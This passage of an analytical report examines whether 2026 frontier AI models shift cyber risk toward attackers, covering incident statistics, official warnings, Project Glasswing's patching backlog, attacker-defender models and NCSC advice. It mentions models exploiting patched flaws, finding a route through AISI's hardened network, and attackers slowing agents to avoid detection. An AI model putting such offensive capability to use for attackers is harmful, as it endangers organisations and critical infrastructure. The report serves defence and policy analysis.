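If new models raise cyber risk, attacks and losses should eventually grow. Incident responders, whom companies call after a break-in, and threat-intelligence teams, who track attackers, count both in yearly reports, usually published the following spring. Complete figures for 2026 will therefore arrive in 2027, so it is too early to say whether attacks, losses or exploited vulnerabilities rose with that year's model releases.

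Older figures show that a rise in attacks can be misleading. TechRider's *Atacurile cibernetice asupra Marii Britanii se intensifică pe fondul dezvoltării AI* (2025) reports that the NCSC received almost 2,000 notifications of attacks in 2024. It classed 90 as significant and 12 as extremely serious, three times as many as the year before. The minister who announced the figures warned in the same speech that AI would make attacks more frequent and intense. But no model could complete any of AISI's expert tasks in 2024, so AI is unlikely to explain most of the increase.

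Chance may explain some of the increase. If extremely serious attacks rose from four to 12, a split at least that uneven would occur about 8% of the time with no change in the underlying rate. Attacks also come in waves, because one criminal group may hit several companies through the same flaw, so large swings are more common than this calculation implies.

The effect of a single release would be even harder to detect. At 90 significant attacks a year, an average quarter would have about 22. If a new model raised that by a fifth, there would be 27, but chance alone can easily move such a count by five in either direction. There are also few periods without a new model to use for comparison, since OpenAI, Anthropic or Google introduced a main model in at least eight of the 14 months from August 2025 to September 2026, and attackers may take months to adopt one.

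Many attacks that use AI are never recorded as AI attacks. Victims may not notice an intrusion or may keep it quiet, and a script usually looks the same to an investigator whether a person or a model wrote it. Activity faster than a person could manage is one of the better signs of AI use, but a careful attacker can slow an agent down. Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign because it could see how the group used Claude. It could not see how people used other companies' models, and nobody can monitor an open-weight model running on a criminal's own computer. The known cases therefore probably overrepresent closed models and careless attackers.

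Proof that attackers used a model would not show how much harm the model caused. Suppose investigators find that a model wrote the program that stole the first password used in the DWP attack. They would still need to know whether the attackers could have written the program themselves, bought it or chosen an easier target. Trials can compare people with and without a model, but no such comparison exists for a real crime. The number of exploited vulnerabilities also doesn't show what would have happened without models, and it depends partly on how quickly defenders install patches.

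Official warnings are mostly forecasts, so they do not fill the gap. ITPro's *DWP cyber attack* quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, on the "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. His agency also considers it highly likely that AI-powered malware will feature in a ransomware attack on critical British infrastructure by 2028. Horne's judgement deserves weight because he sees reports that companies keep from the public, but his prediction is not evidence that the rise has happened.

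Aguirre and colleagues propose that AI developers and threat-intelligence teams build a shared database linking the misuse of models to malicious activity. A developer could then report the date it banned an account, and an incident responder could check whether attacks on a client stopped at the same time. Enough such matches would give a first estimate of how much work attackers delegate to models. The estimate would cover only models whose developers can see how people use them.

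## Whether defenders are falling behind

Stronger attackers do little extra harm if defenders improve just as fast. In 2026, AI developers and security agencies warned several times that defenders might not keep up. The predictions differ, and most are too vague to check.

### What the warnings predict, and by when

The most pessimistic wording comes from a draft blog post about Claude Mythos that Anthropic had not yet published. Nolan (2026) reported in late March, in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, that the company had left the draft in a publicly searchable data store. In it, Anthropic wrote that Mythos foreshadowed models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

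Anthropic confirmed that the material was its own but described it as early drafts it had considered for publication. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026), two versions later surfaced online that differed only in the model's name. The wording therefore seems authentic, though it was never an official forecast.

On 22 June 2026, the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, issued a joint warning (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). They expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote, "The timeline is not years, it is months." The headline of a TechRadar article published the next day (Fadilpašić, *'Act now'*, 2026) referred to "AI models specialized for cyber attacks", which the agencies had not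 mentioned.

In August, more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned in an open letter of a "limited window" to strengthen defences (CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026)). The letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, predicts that attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months".

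OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman made a similar case in *The Defender's Window* that summer, after the intrusion into Hugging Face. He admits that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do in the real world. He expects attackers using AI to find old flaws in many existing systems "soon", but thinks AI may end up favouring defenders.

| Warning | Prediction | When |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, leaked March 2026 | Models will exploit flaws in ways that far outpace defenders | "Upcoming", with no date |
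| Five Eyes agencies, June 2026 | Models will transform attack and defence | Months, not years |
| Brockman, summer 2026 | Attackers will find old flaws in many systems | "Soon" |
| Open letter, August 2026 | Attacks will become far more widespread and sophisticated | "In the coming months" |
| NCSC, November 2026 | Britain should be prepared for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure | Within two years |

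Only the leaked draft predicts that attackers will outpace defenders. The other warnings forecast more attacks or faster change, and the people who issued them think defenders can still influence the outcome. The NCSC's warning, reported in The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*, is the only one with a deadline. To check it, investigators would still have to establish that an attack was "AI-powered".

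The developers have a commercial interest in these warnings. The open letter urges every organisation to use AI for defence, and Brockman recommends OpenAI's own tools, though he adds that competitors' tools may do as well. The Five Eyes agencies, which do not sell AI models, gave a similar timescale.

### The case that attackers will gain

The pessimistic argument starts from how much easier it has become to find flaws. About 50 organisations had early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Within weeks, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure for other companies, found 2,000 bugs and considered 400 of them serious.

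Models also turn flaws into attacks quickly. A patch can help attackers, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. On ExploitBench, which supplies the patches, GPT-6 Astra exploited every flaw at least once. The Five Eyes agencies wrote that AI was shrinking the time between when a flaw is discovered and when it is exploited, but did not say by how much.

Repairs are harder to speed up. Somebody has to confirm the flaw, write a fix and check that it breaks nothing else. Every user then has to install the fix, which may mean restarting a machine that a hospital ward or factory depends on. The agencies were especially concerned about operational systems with long update cycles.

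If AI models help attackers write exploits faster, a firm can become less safe without changing its own practices. Suppose it installs every patch seven days after release. If attackers need three weeks from release to write an exploit, the firm is protected in time, but if a model cuts that to one day, the firm is exposed for six days with each serious patch. A firm that installs patches within 12 hours would still be safe from this kind of attack, though not from zero-days.

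In November, Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said he expected more incidents because attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a much larger scale. He did not think AI had created new ways to attack. His agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had already warned in October 2025 that AI would reveal more flaws than organisations could sort through and fix. The Independent's *AI will 'pain whole swathe of UK economy before providing net benefit'* quotes him as expecting a "painful correction" for companies that cannot use AI to defend themselves. He still thought the country would end up "in a far better situation".

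### The case for defenders

Unlike most attackers, a company defending itself has the source code of its own products, knows how it has configured its systems and can test them without hiding. In XBOW's trials, Mythos Preview's lead over its predecessor was larger when both models could read the source code, which suggests that access to the code matters. That access gives defenders no advantage with open-source software, because attackers can read the same code.

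Defenders can also remove a flaw for good. One repair to a shared library protects every product that takes the update, and an attacker relying on that flaw has to find another. Developers can look for flaws before release, too. Brockman writes that OpenAI has begun training models to write extremely secure code, and he hopes they will help with formal verification, which is mathematically proving that a program has certain properties. These are plans more than results, and they do little for the old software that companies already run.

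If attackers and defenders were equally good at finding software flaws, attackers would still have other options. A guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, argues that the advantage would then move to areas where people still add something, such as niche skills, attacks on physical equipment and dishonest insiders. For example, a company could fix nearly all its software and still lose its data to a disgruntled employee.

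A simple calculation, with invented numbers, shows when better tools for both sides help defenders. Suppose that a program has 100 flaws and that each side independently finds any given flaw with probability *p*. Defenders repair a share *f* of the flaws they find before anyone can use them. The number left for attackers is then

usable flaws = 100 × *p* × (1 − *p* × *f*)

| Chance that each side finds a flaw | Defenders fix all they find | They fix half | They fix 10% |
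|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 38 | 48 |
| 90% | 9 | 50 | 82 |

The share of flaws that defenders fix matters as much as the number they find. If they fix everything they find, better tools first help attackers and later help defenders. If they fix half or less, every improvement leaves attackers with more usable flaws. This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect. Two sides using the same model would tend to find the same flaws, so defenders would fix more of those that attackers know about. But the calculation also ignores the new flaws that programmers keep adding.

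### How many flaws people have fixed

Anthropic keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. A message archived by Openwall (2026), which hosts a mailing list on open-source security, preserves the first count, and Anthropic (2026) gives a later one.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
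| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| No known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unpatched flaws tripled between the two dates, even though the share of flaws that had been patched doubled. Over that period, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and learned of about 23 patches a week. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported no more flaws.

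In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, an early criticism, Schneier (2026) welcomed the discoveries but found it strange that almost none of the flaws had a patch. He also objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic had partly explained the lack of patches in May, noting that software makers usually have 90 days to repair a flaw before its finder publishes it, and that most of that time remained.

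That explanation no longer works, because the 90 days had run out by 20 August for all 1,596 flaws Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 629 patches known in November were for those flaws, about 60% of the flaws would still have had no known patch.

Anthropic's other explanations are better. Some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it, so the count of repairs is probably too low. Maintainers were also overloaded before Mythos, partly by other people's poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, but that average leaves out flaws that were still unpatched, including the slowest cases.

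The backlog also contains many reports that matter little. In May, maintainers had patched 75 of the roughly 530 flaws rated high or critical, or 14%, compared with about 2% of the others, so they were apparently dealing with the worst ones first. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), written for VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, examines Anthropic's more detailed ledger. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic had also withdrawn 245 findings, more than the 202 that the ledger listed as fixed.

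Garrity found that Anthropic's figures were inconsistent, since the dashboard listed 421 patches at the time. His own figure, that people had fixed only 0.8% of the findings, makes the share fixed look too low. It divides the fixes by 26,153 findings, which appear to be what Anthropic calls "candidates". Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every distinct crash or suspected flaw before anyone has checked it. But the share fixed is low even when weak reports are excluded. If only half of the 4,458 unpatched reports deserved a repair, maintainers would have fixed 22% of the worthwhile ones by November.

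Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Customers of Claude Security, Anthropic's scanning tool, used the weaker Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That is about 100 a day, compared with about three a day for flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but Anthropic argues convincingly that companies are faster because they can assign staff to their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

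OpenAI offers less evidence for its tools, apart from the flaws its researchers found in Firefox. Brockman does not say how many flaws the company's customers have fixed. He describes asking GPT-5.6 Sol to check his personal website, where it found 13 weaknesses in 15 minutes and repaired them within about an hour. Many were probably not exploitable on their own. A small site with one owner is also about the easiest case, because he needed nobody's permission to change it and a mistake would have inconvenienced few people.

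Defenders are therefore falling behind in one important area, repairing open-source software with too few paid maintainers. The data do not show the same for well-staffed software makers. A patch also protects only the users who install it, and the data do not cover installation because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project has fixed it.

### What restricted access buys

Developers restrict their strongest cyber models so that defenders can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same tools. In the leaked draft, Anthropic called this a "head start". It began its Glasswing programme with about 50 partners in April 2026 and planned to add about 150 organisations in June, each of which had to meet security requirements (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). OpenAI's similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets approved teams use a special model for work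 such as investigating break-ins and analysing malicious software.

The invented program with 100 flaws shows how much such a head start helps. Suppose both sides find half the flaws, and then only defenders get a better model, which finds 90%. If defenders fix everything they find, the number of unfixed flaws that attackers find falls from 25 to 5. If they fix only 10% of what they find, it falls from 48 to 46. Once attackers get the better model too, the number rises to 9 in the first case and 82 in the second. Keeping the model from attackers delays the harm in both cases, but the benefit lasts only if defenders fix the flaws they find.

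Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which leaves defenders little time compared with the usual pace of repair. If a software maker takes the full 90 days to write a patch and users then get the customary 45 days to install it, the process takes about four and a half months. The 90 days can't start until the maintainers receive the flaw. Garrity calculated that almost five months into Glasswing, only about 10% of the findings had reached them, because people had to check the findings first.

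Waiting to report flaws also has risks. Garrity found that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Someone else had presumably discovered at least some of them in the meantime, and an attacker could have done the same.

Several things erode the head start besides the passing of time:

- **Open-weight releases.** Nobody controls access to these models, as The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes.
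- **Other developers.** The RUSI commentary points to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and to a Chinese security company, 360 Digital Security Group, which has reported progress with its own system for finding flaws. One company's restrictions do not bind the others.
- **Public versions.** In May, Anthropic wrote that no company had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone. It released Fable 5 the following month. Attackers then had to get past its safeguards, but no longer needed approval to try.

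Restrictions also keep out defenders. A group of two hundred organisations can include the makers of the most widely used software, but not every hospital or water company that runs it. The signatories of the open letter want governments to widen trusted access, especially for the supply chains of critical infrastructure. But each additional organisation is another place where someone could steal or misuse access.

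Defenders without access to Mythos have alternatives. Anthropic says many generally available models can already find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones. Lack of access to Mythos is probably not the main problem for a company with years of unrepaired weaknesses.

### What the NCSC thinks defenders can still do

After the Astra models took over AISI's hardened network, Peter Haigh of the NCSC published advice that relies more on reducing attackers' opportunities than on finding flaws faster. According to Help Net Security, he told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. His main recommendations were to:

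- remove unnecessary access from the internet, keep a record of what remains exposed and who owns it, and put those systems behind a company login or private network;
- patch flaws within hours rather than days;
- monitor continuously for intruders, and prepare to isolate and restore affected systems;
- use passkeys, which replace passwords with a cryptographic key on the user's device, or at least a second step at login;
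- protect administrators' accounts, keep tested backups and rehearse the response to an attack.

The advice fits how most known attacks begin. In the year to August 2026, 88% of the incidents at large organisations started through public-facing applications, deceptive emails, misused accounts or remote services, according to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*. A system that can't be reached from the internet is much harder to attack through a public-facing application, even if it has an unpatched flaw, and passkeys make stolen passwords far less useful. Defenders can take both measures without having to find flaws before a model does.

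The same NCSC figures show no sign that defences had collapsed by then. The agency counted 80 nationally significant incidents in the year, compared with the roughly 90 significant incidents it reported for 2024, though the categories may differ. But the year ended just before OpenAI released Astra and before the NCSC noticed a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks.

Patching within hours is the hardest recommendation to follow. A hasty update can stop a system from working, and the people who would test it may be asleep when it arrives. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* (2026) specifies that Haigh meant this for systems that must stay exposed to the internet. Reducing exposure comes first, because a company can patch ten exposed systems quickly far more easily than a thousand.

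Monitoring gives defenders another chance to stop an intruder who gets in. Haigh thinks attacks like those in AISI's test would be detectable, but detection helps only if somebody reacts in time. A night shift could disconnect the affected machines, but a company that reads its alerts the next morning might be too late.

Defenders can also use models for this work. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, a joint work by AISI and the NCSC, describes using AI to strengthen systems, investigate threats and automate the response. AISI's hardened network illustrates why this might be necessary. Diario TI reports that the NCSC had reviewed the network's design without finding a complete route to the goal, and that the models then found one. A router error that the testers had missed helped them, but a defender's model could have looked for such errors too.

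According to Infosecurity Magazine, Haigh acknowledges that his advice is old and only the urgency is new. Organisations therefore do not have to wait for new technology, but many have ignored the same advice for years, and a warning about AI does not give them more staff or money. Operators of old equipment that they cannot scan, patch or monitor face the greatest difficulty. Haigh tells them to replace any such system that faces the internet or take it offline, and to assume until then that someone may already have broken in.
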